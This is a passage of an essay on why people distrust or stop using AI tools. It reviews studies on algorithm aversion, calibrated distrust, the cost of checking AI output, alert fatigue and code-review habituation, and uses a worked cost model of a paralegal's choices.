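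Some people stop using AI tools for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, one student reported avoiding ChatGPT for coursework because they wanted to do the work themselves. That student may judge ChatGPT's abilities accurately. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* sorted the ethical reasons scientists gave for not adopting AI coding tools. Environmental concerns came up 25 times, concerns about AI companies and their practices 24 times, and mistrust of AI systems 13 times. Those scientists had not adopted the tools, but people who leave could have the same reasons.

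Distrust can also be about whose interests a system serves. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using an AI's estimates of customers' risk of illness. A customer could reasonably distrust the AI even if independent agencies had certified it, since the insurer profits from high estimates. They add that people who distrust a workplace or commercial system can often only stop using it or use it despite their doubts. Where nobody can check the output, the paralegal's middle option doesn't exist, and leaving may be the only way to act on well-founded distrust.

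A weaker conclusion survives these objections. Someone who leaves early has miscalibrated trust if she left because she underestimated how reliable the tool was at the task. Even if her low opinion was accurate, leaving was a mistake if she would have been better off using the tool and checking its output. In both cases, she also lost her best source of evidence about whether she was right.

### How to tell them apart

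Users and researchers usually don't know p, so they have to judge whether distrust is calibrated by looking at the distrust itself. Calibrated distrust is specific to a task, based on evidence and open to revision. Recent interview studies of people who use AI for only some of their work give examples.

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at software companies in Brazil. The participants used AI to lay out web pages, write automated tests and recall bits of syntax. They avoided it for decisions about a system's architecture, for business rules (the logic that encodes how a particular company works) and for configuring infrastructure. Their choice depended more often on whether they could check the result than on deadlines or the difficulty of the task. One didn't trust AI to configure cloud servers because he didn't know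 how to do it himself and couldn't have judged the answer.

We would expect this from the paralegal's costs. A person who can't check the output can only use it unchecked or do without the tool, so the tool has to be right 82% of the time to be worth using. Another developer ignored this limit and let AI write a business rule he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse the operations. But the paralegal could do the job perfectly by herself, unlike a junior developer who has never configured a server. Avoiding AI for unfamiliar work is sensible only if there is a better alternative, such as a senior colleague with time to help.

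Specific distrust also depends on the stakes. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while using AI tools to search for and summarise papers. Ten of them kept AI to low-stakes tasks, such as getting a general overview of a field. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes don't make ChatGPT less accurate, but they make errors more harmful, so it makes sense to require greater accuracy before accepting an answer unchecked. The respondent described this as lower trust, but it leads to the right behaviour, which is checking important answers.

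Someone with calibrated distrust can usually say what it is based on. One researcher whom Gautam and Choi watched remembered telling ChatGPT that a citation it had given her didn't exist. Another had abandoned AI tools altogether, but only after they repeatedly gave him confident answers that had little to do with his questions, so his abandonment wasn't preemptive. By contrast, *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025), a survey of 178 instructors at one US university, found that most had little direct experience of using AI for teaching. Many said they trusted it but verified, while some gave answers that suggested "blind distrust".

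A borderline case comes from Ryser and colleagues, whose questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, a plausible answer that is false. One respondent, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, had not known that hallucinations occur and wondered after seeing the example whether to give up ChatGPT altogether. The example was evidence that ChatGPT can be wrong, but the researchers had chosen it because it was wrong, so it didn't show how often the summaries were wrong. Checking a few of the summaries against the original texts would have been a better response than leaving.

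Asking a person what would make her use the tool for that task again can show whether her distrust is open to revision. A paralegal with calibrated distrust could name a change, such as a lower error rate or a summary that linked each point to a clause in the contract. One of Bastos and Ribeiro's interns avoided AI at work because people can recognise its style of writing. Better accuracy wouldn't change his mind, so his reason isn't distrust of the tool's reliability. Revision can also go too far. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked AI's answers at first and stopped as they came to trust it. Stopping would be wise for the paralegal only if the tool were right more than 93% of the time, and a few good weeks are not enough to show that.

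These studies can't show how common calibrated distrust is compared with leaving early, because nearly everyone in them was still using AI. Bastos and Ribeiro recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and only five of Ryser and colleagues' 192 respondents had never used a chatbot of this kind. People also overstate how carefully they use AI. Ryser and colleagues cite a KPMG and University of Melbourne study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Some of their own respondents said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, but then admitted accepting its summaries uncritically.

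## Expecting errors that have not been seen

People who give up a tool before it fails may be expecting it to fail. A common explanation is algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, participants trusted a statistical model more than themselves until they saw its results, so these experiments don't support many people's view that it means distrusting machines by default.

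### What the algorithm aversion experiments tested

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whose forecasts would earn them money. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of information also made forecasts.

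The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, and a third did both. The control group had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten applicants, and nobody could edit the model's forecasts.

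The model was the better bet. It would have earned the average participant $1.78, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and estimated how many forecasts would be within 5 percentiles:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in model | Confidence in self | Model's forecasts expected to be close | Own forecasts expected to be close |
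|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Own results | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share, worked out from the bonuses | | | 18% | 14% |

The control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves and expected it to be close more than twice as often as it was, so they did not distrust it by default. People who had seen only the model's results expected it to be close only 28% of the time, which was better calibrated. But they made worse choices, because they still expected their own forecasts to be close 33% of the time, without having seen any evidence of their own accuracy. Everyone gave these ratings after choosing, so some people may have been justifying their choice.

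The other studies produced the same pattern. In Study 2, 206 people saw both sets of results, under three payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b were run online and had people rank US states by airline passengers, where their errors were about twice as large as the model's. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and another person. Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four studies that compared groups. This held even among people who had watched it beat the human forecaster, although in Study 3a that difference could have been due to chance.

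This evidence is about people leaving after they see errors, which is disappointment rather than preemptive abandonment. No group watched the model get everything right and then chose whether to rely on it. The one hint of something closer to preemptive abandonment comes from Study 3b. Among participants who had not seen the model perform but thought it more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 37% still bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that aversion must have causes besides seeing errors.

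One possible explanation is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief was accurate for a fixed formula, but it is less accurate for ChatGPT, whose underlying model changes often.

### Do people distrust chatbots from the start?

People seem to react less strongly to errors by chatbots than to errors by forecasting formulas. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves, and a correct diagram paid $0.50. Average bids were lower in the groups that saw more errors, but participants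 still bid $0.21 after five errors, compared with $0.24 after three and $0.27 after one.

The low starting point is more interesting. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would bid the chance of success times $0.50:

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid if the tool keeps performing as it did | Average bid | Success rate implied by the average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
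| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

People who had seen a tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as though it would work about half the time. They seem to have expected errors they hadn't seen. But they may have doubted their own instructions rather than the tool, and many people bid cautiously when they could lose money. A low bid would be calibrated if the new diagrams were harder than the ones the bidder had watched, or if the bidder was bad at describing diagrams.

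Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people trusted a chatbot by default. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. For some participants the chatbot was instructed to always argue for the right answer, for others always for the wrong one, and for the rest each half the time. People relied on it heavily in the early conversations, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. In one experiment they followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time.

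It made some sense for people to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students chose between two options and got 47% right, no better than guessing, so participants had little to lose. The chatbot may also have argued better than the human advisers. Still, if people distrusted chatbots by default, they should have resisted the advice at the start, before they had any evidence, and they didn't.

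### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to look at meta-analyses, which pool many studies. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the ratings. Here a negative d means that people preferred a human to an AI. If people rated advice from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.21 would mean that they rated the AI's advice about 0.3 points lower than the human's on average.

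*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that, on average, people rated AI slightly lower than humans. If we picked one person who had rated the AI and one who had rated the human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. The change over time was clearest in people's judgments of how competent AI is. That would fit with people revising their opinions as AI improved, although they may just have become used to it.

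Another meta-analysis, by Xin Qin and colleagues, looked for the conditions under which people prefer AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes its 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when two things were true: they saw it as more capable than humans at the task, and they thought the task didn't call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. The supplement to the paper, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, gives the value of d for each combination. These are the figures after the researchers removed eight outliers, with the rough chance that a random person's rating of the AI would beat another's rating of the human:

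| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 (58%) | −0.43 (38%) |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 (37%) | −0.36 (40%) |

The supplement repeats the analysis in other ways, and the top left cell is the only positive one each time. But results vary a lot between studies within each cell, and even in the top left, a new study could plausibly find a slight preference for humans. The averages also mix people who had seen mistakes with people who hadn't, because the studies include Dietvorst and colleagues' and at least one other about algorithms that make errors.

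The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms they couldn't see. Qin and colleagues also found that people were more favourable to AI in what they said than in what they did, which matters here because giving up a tool is an action.

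Beliefs about both of Qin's conditions can be calibrated. Someone's belief that AI is less capable than a human at a task is calibrated if it is true and they would notice if it stopped being true. An opinion based on a 2023 chatbot probably meets neither requirement.

The wish for personal treatment is harder to judge. MIT Sloan gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for spotting skin cancer because they think medical decisions should consider their circumstances. Their preference is calibrated if those circumstances affect the diagnosis and the AI doesn't know about them. For example, a patient may know that a mole has changed in the last month, which a single photograph can't show. If the AI is just as accurate for people like her, being an individual is no reason to expect an error, though she may still want a human doctor for other reasons, such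 as being able to ask questions.

### Trusting oneself more

People may reject a tool's answers because they trust their own more, even if they don't think badly of the tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Respondents had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

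Kahn and colleagues counted a case as algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the respondent didn't follow it. They report rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was wrong, so they are not the rates at which people rejected correct advice.

The 718 cases of "aversion" also seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. The 702 members of the public did five easier trials each, or 3,510 in total. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 trials should have included it, close to the paper's total of 1,592. The advice was right about half the time, which gives roughly 800 correct recommendations. If all 718 cases were rejections of correct advice, people rejected about 90% of it. Many of these respondents had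 probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

Other results suggest that little of this was distrust of AI. The public changed their answers after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of human ones, and the cadets after 6.5% and 6.1%. People averse to algorithms would be expected to follow the human analyst more. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

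Trusting yourself over a tool is calibrated if your own record is better than the tool's. When there are two possible answers and a cadet and the AI make their mistakes independently, a cadet who disagrees with the AI should switch only if it is right more often than she is. The cadets got 77% right in practice, so a cadet who did as well in the real trials should have ignored any AI that was right less than 77% of the time. The advice in this experiment was right about half the time. The cadets weren't told this, but those who ignored all of it lost no accuracy on average.

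The public had less reason for confidence, since they got only 52% right in practice. They also paid less attention to evidence about the adviser. Some recommendations came with a note that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested, and others with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' caution depended on how well tested the adviser was, as calibrated distrust should.

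### Misjudging time and effort

People may also stop using a tool because they expect it to waste their time. They are bad at predicting this, but they mostly err by overestimating how much time a tool will save. In three studies with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) gave people small tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others did them.

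| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants knew roughly how fast they worked alone but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. The easiest tasks took ten seconds longer with AI than without it. Participants used GPT-4o, an old model by the end of 2026, but a faster one would save only limited time because they spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds on the answer.

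People expected AI to save them nearly a minute and it saved almost nothing, but trying it made them more likely to choose it later. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. So misjudged time savings probably cause more overuse than early quitting, at least in the few minutes after first use.

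Expecting an AI tool to save no time is calibrated for tasks this small. Someone who stops asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56 is right to stop, even though she hasn't seen it make an error. But every task in these studies took less than five minutes, so she would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot can't save time on a 40-page report. She would be judging the whole tool by one of its uses, which is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity.

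### Learning from other people's failures

Many people first hear of an AI error in the news. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants overwhelmingly thought that failures like those in the scenarios they discussed were likely in real life. They rated failures in how people use AI, such as not disclosing that they used it, as most likely. The researchers suggest that news coverage may be one reason, since the press also reports these failures most often.

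News of one AI system's failure also affects what people think of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on AI in public services, some using real news articles. In one real case, an Arkansas AI system for allocating disability benefits wrongly cut people's hours of care. Participants who learned of an AI's failure generalized it to another AI more than those who learned of a person's failure generalized it to another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people tending to see AI systems as all alike, as they often do with groups they don't belong to.

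*Algorithmic Transference* is about government systems that people can't choose, but *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found a similar effect in four experiments in different settings. The second paper traces the effect to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, which is similar to what Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought of the statistical model.

Distrusting one system because another failed is calibrated if the two share the feature that caused the failure. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy from different suppliers or build their own systems, so one agency's failure is weak evidence about another agency's system. But many chatbots run on the same few companies' models. If two legal research tools use the same model and neither checks citations against a database, an invented citation in one is good reason to expect them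 in the other.

People may also carry distrust from one task to another. According to an abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, and they infer too much about how an AI will do elsewhere when it fails at something easy. Anthis and colleagues expected their participants to do this too, but errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

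A news story is also poor evidence of how often a tool fails. Suppose lawyers use a tool for a million filings a year. If it invents a citation in 1% of them, there are 10,000 bad filings, and if it does so in 20%, there are 200,000. A reporter could easily find one in either case, so the story should barely change a reader's estimate of the error rate. She can learn from it that a kind of error exists, and therefore what to check, and that an error does more harm than she thought. Quitting the tool because of the story is calibrated if she now knows of an error that she couldn't catch and whose consequences she couldn't accept.

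In law, such stories seem to have affected people's reputations as well as their expectations. One participant in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) said that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. But participants in every field the paper covered also described warming to AI tools as they had more contact with them.

Learning about errors can lower people's trust in AI tools and lead some of them to use the tools less. When Ryser and colleagues asked how hallucinations had affected people's trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 31% probably lost trust when they read the questionnaire's example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Two participants reported using the tools less, and others said they had returned to more traditional sources, such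 as ordinary web searches.

Some people keep using AI tools that they never expected to be accurate. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a participant called Rhonda had to make a presentation for investors herself after her chatbot let her down, but she kept using it because it had helped her in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult. Another participant said that "trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". Expecting errors therefore isn't enough to explain why others stop. The two groups may differ in how much harm the errors would do them, or in how much work it takes to find them.

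## The effort of checking as a reason to leave

Judging an AI tool's answer takes effort even when the answer is correct, so someone could give up a tool that has never made a mistake. The best evidence comes from the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which the advice was always sound and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

### Sound advice that people stopped taking

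All 455 participants received the AI's advice on the first two and last two of the eight decisions. On two of the middle four, chosen at random, 242 participants saw "No advice available" while the others received advice as usual. The researchers had told the 242 that the AI would give advice only when it was highly valuable, but they withheld it at random, so the advice this group received was no better than the other group's.

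They called the 115 people who rated their own financial skill in the top 30% "experts". These people were not professionals, and their first choices were only a little better than everyone else's. The table shows the last two decisions, along with the mental burden that participants reported at the end, from 1 to 5:

| | Accepted the advice | First choice was good | Final choice was good | Burden |
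|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, always advised (55) | 38.2% | 65% | 78% | 2.64 |
| Self-rated experts, advice sometimes withheld (60) | 53.3% | 71% | 87% | 2.14 |
| Others, always advised (158) | 73.4% | 61% | 90% | 2.81 |
| Others, advice sometimes withheld (182) | 68.1% | 60% | 85% | 2.81 |

Experts who always received advice started with slightly better choices than the non-experts and ended with worse ones, because they rejected advice that would have helped them. Experts accepted more advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it. Non-experts accepted a little less, which fits earlier findings that people dislike refusals, but that five-point drop could be due to chance.

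The experts' acceptance also changed during the experiment. To measure this, Wolczynski and colleagues looked only at decisions where an expert's first choice was wrong. They compared the decisions before the two groups' treatment diverged with those afterwards. The counts below follow from their percentages and their total of 182 decisions:

| Self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong | Accepted before | Accepted after |
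|---|---|---|
| Always advised | 56.7% (17 of 30) | 41.4% (24 of 58) |
| Advice sometimes withheld | 60.6% (20 of 33) | 67.2% (41 of 61) |

If the always-advised experts had kept accepting advice at their earlier rate, they would have accepted about 33 of the 58 later recommendations instead of 24. A decline of about nine decisions could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The 25.8-point gap between the two groups afterwards is stronger evidence (p = 0.013).

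Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts tired of reconciling the advice with their own judgment. Each explanation ran to 150–250 words. On the last two decisions, the experts who always received advice averaged 48 seconds on their first choice and another 43 seconds reading the advice and settling on a final answer. The advice nearly doubled the time they spent on questions they thought they could already answer.

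The burden scores offer some support for this explanation. Participants rated statements such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI", and experts reported about 20% less burden when the AI had sometimes withheld advice. But they gave these ratings after the last decision, so some may have called the advice hard to use because they had rejected it. Lower burden also accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point difference in acceptance. The statistical model assumed that any other effect of withholding advice was the same for experts and non-experts, so the analysis could not have shown another cause that affected only experts.

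Burden can't be the whole explanation, because the non-experts reported more of it than the experts and still accepted far more advice. An expert who doesn't want to weigh the advice can keep her own answer, which she thinks is good, but a non-expert has less faith in hers and may find it easier to accept the AI's.

A different explanation is that the experts thought they had seen the AI fail. In the always-advised group, the AI twice recommended the other good option even to people who had already picked a good one. An expert who was sure of her first choice could take this for a mistake, and her withdrawal would then be a response to disappointment rather than preemptive. Two results count against this explanation. Experts whom the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept its advice later. And although the always-advised experts relied on the AI less than the other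 experts did, they had about as much confidence in its recommendations on the last two decisions (78 and 76 out of 100).

The experiment lasted only 15 minutes and the expert groups were small, but it suggests that people can start accepting less advice even when the advice contains no errors.

### Radiologists and alert fatigue

Hospitals had similar problems before chatbots. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a ten-month observational study, begun in 2019, of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The radiologists examined a scan, formed a judgment and then clicked to see the AI's result, much as participants do in advice-taking experiments. In all three departments, the AI usually disagreed with them and gave no reasons.

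Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI's results. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and compared older scans. They sometimes changed their minds and sometimes overruled the AI. One said that it was "worth the extra time in my mind".

The breast cancer radiologists assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each. They glanced at the AI's marks and mostly dismissed them. One said of a typical result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

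The third group estimated the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. They had been keen to use their AI tool, which had matched radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95% of published test cases. But it gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, while their textbook had one reference image for each year of age. Unlike the breast radiologists, who didn't have time to check the AI's results, this group had almost nothing to check them against. They could only look at the same X-ray and book again, so they rarely changed their estimates.

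The breast radiologists considered many of the marks false alarms, so by this report's definition they had seen failures, or thought they had. The hospital lacked the long-term records of patients' health that would have shown who was right. But Lebovitz and colleagues observed that radiologists who didn't examine the AI's results either ignored them or accepted them without much thought. They attribute both responses to the radiologists being unable to relate the AI's answer to what they knew.

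Doctors also receive automatic alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due a vaccine. Doctors who get so many that they stop responding are usually said to have "alert fatigue." This could be because they have too much to sort through, or because they become used to an alert and stop noticing it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance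 didn't depend on how many patients they saw, and it didn't fall over time for newly introduced reminders. These results fit the first explanation better than the second.

If a doctor's acceptance rate falls by 30% with each additional reminder, sending her more reminders can lead her to act on fewer. Suppose she gets three per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. Two more would cut her acceptance rate to about 10%, and she would accept 0.5 per visit. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and didn't change how many reminders each received, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the pattern.

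Alert fatigue is still common. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and in some cases nurses had turned the alarms off or avoided them. False alarms were a large part of the problem, so this is again a reaction to errors as well as to effort. Giving up on a tool does remove the effort of weighing its output, and in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said that alerts they didn't rely on caused them no fatigue.

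### What happens when checking takes longer

The paralegal's choice between working alone, accepting the AI's summary and checking it first shows why people respond to this effort in opposite ways. Checking took her 15 minutes in the earlier example. Let it now take c minutes and leave the other numbers alone. Working by herself still costs 60 minutes and accepting the summary unchecked still costs 5 + 300(1 − p), where p is the chance that the summary is right. Checked use now costs

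5 + c + 84(1 − p)

Checking costs the same as working alone when 1 − p = (55 − c)/84, and the same as accepting unchecked when 1 − p = c/216. These two thresholds move towards each other as c rises:

| Minutes needed to check | Work alone if p is below | Check if p is between | Accept unchecked if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 40% and 98% | 98% |
| 15 | 52% | 52% and 93% | 93% |
| 25 | 64% | 64% and 88% | 88% |
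| 35 | 76% | 76% and 84% | 84% |
| 45 | 82% | never | 82% |

The two thresholds meet when (55 − c)/84 = c/216, which gives c = 39.6. If checking takes more than about 40 minutes, it is never the best option, however reliable the tool is. With a 45-minute check, checking beats working alone only if p is above 88%, and beats accepting the summary unchecked only if p is below 79%. No tool can meet both conditions, so she should do the work herself if p is below 82% and accept the summary unchecked if it is above.

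Suppose two paralegals use the same tool. One thinks it is right 75% of the time and the other thinks 90%. When checking takes 15 minutes, both check, so their disagreement doesn't affect their work. When it takes 45 minutes, the more doubtful paralegal stops using the tool, while the other keeps using it without checking.

One of the two paralegals is making a mistake, and which one depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right 85% of the time, accepting its summaries takes 50 minutes per contract on average, so the paralegal who left is under-relying on it and wastes an average of 10 minutes per contract. If it is right 75% of the time, accepting takes 80 minutes, so the one who stopped checking is over-relying on it and wastes 20. Quick checking protects people who trust a tool too much or too little, and they lose that protection when checking takes a long time.

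For the same reason, someone can stop using a tool that is always right. If the tool never made a mistake, the first paralegal could accept each summary in 5 minutes. But she thinks it is right 75% of the time and can't spare the time for the 45-minute checks that would correct her, so she writes every summary herself and spends 55 minutes longer than necessary on each.

Checking can take more effort even when the tool hasn't changed. A check that takes 15 minutes in the morning may take much longer when the user is tired or the tool produces longer summaries. The effort also depends on what the user knows. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. It describes this burden as regressive, meaning it falls most heavily on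 those least able to bear it. A student who doesn't understand a topic has the most trouble checking an explanation of it.

The comparison assumes that people know how burdensome each option is and choose the least burdensome one, which nobody does exactly. People can also check partially, by skimming the summary and catching only obvious errors. Skimming may feel like checking while protecting them little more than blind acceptance would.

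### Who stops checking and who leaves

Most of the recent evidence is about people who keep using AI but check it less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research that found people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they didn't check because it would defeat the purpose of using AI: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another respondent wanted suggestions for quick and easy ways to check.

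People may be willing to skip checks almost from the start. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that helps researchers review the literature, and 22 said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Those who expected the system to save them more time were more willing, though the correlation was modest (0.30). None had completed a full review, so they were guessing about the time saved. The researchers think both answers partly reflect a general liking for AI assistance.

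The best behavioural records come from software, where programmers normally review one another's code before adding it to a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, the share of AI changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. The AI's changes had not become smaller, so a drop in size does not explain the rise. The researchers suspect that reviewers were approving out of habit as their workload grew. But reviewers may also have learned which kinds of AI code they could trust, in which case some of the increase would be good calibration. Settling this would require knowing how many bugs they let through.

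*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on code written with AI as they had on code in early 2024. The figure for code written without AI was 46%, which means that much of the decline had little to do with whether AI was used. Reviewers may have had more code to read and therefore less time for each line.

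Some programmers react to the load by checking more carefully. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' online discussions, proposes that people who are sceptical of AI code review it more deeply and more slowly. It also proposes that people become less motivated to review as reviews take up more of their time. If both are right, careful reviewers would lose motivation first. Both are hypotheses, though, and people who are fed up with reviewing may be more likely to post about it.

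A reviewer whose job includes approving AI code can't easily avoid it, so when checking takes too much effort, we would expect her to over-rely on the AI and approve code unchecked. Under-reliance should appear where the AI is easy to ignore, such as when it reviews code and humans receive its comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 45% of surveyed developers said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to, and 23% said they sometimes saw this when they thought a response was necessary. The first figure is weak evidence of under-reliance, because many of those comments may not have needed a response. The second is better evidence, although it depends on respondents' judgment of which comments needed one.

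*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at a German university over six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while respondents' confidence that they could prove an answer correct fell for the harder problems. But the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, who were not all the same people each time, and there was no comparison group.

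Even people who check may accept the AI's answer when checking becomes hard. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot. Some who remained uncertain then agreed with the chatbot instead of looking further.

Making checks easier may not prevent over-reliance if people also copy one another. In the computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), the effort of checking was one of the main causes of over-reliance in the riskiest conditions. But reducing that effort alone didn't prevent it, because simulated users still imitated others who accepted AI output unchecked. Making checks visible to others worked better. The result depends on the assumed strength of imitation, which the modellers have not yet measured in real workplaces.

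Overseeing AI can tire people who don't want to stop using it. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, report a survey of 1,488 US workers by the consultancy BCG. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents, and they were often early adopters and the most excited about the technology. The survey linked the fatigue to more errors and to plans to leave their jobs, but this doesn't show that tired workers would stop using AI.

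## Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

Some people would stop using an AI tool even if it never made a mistake and its answers took no effort to check. They may want to keep their information private, object to AI on moral grounds, enjoy doing the work themselves, fear losing a skill, or worry about what colleagues will think. Their decision to stop isn't a judgment about how often the tool is right.

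### Privacy, morals, pride and skill

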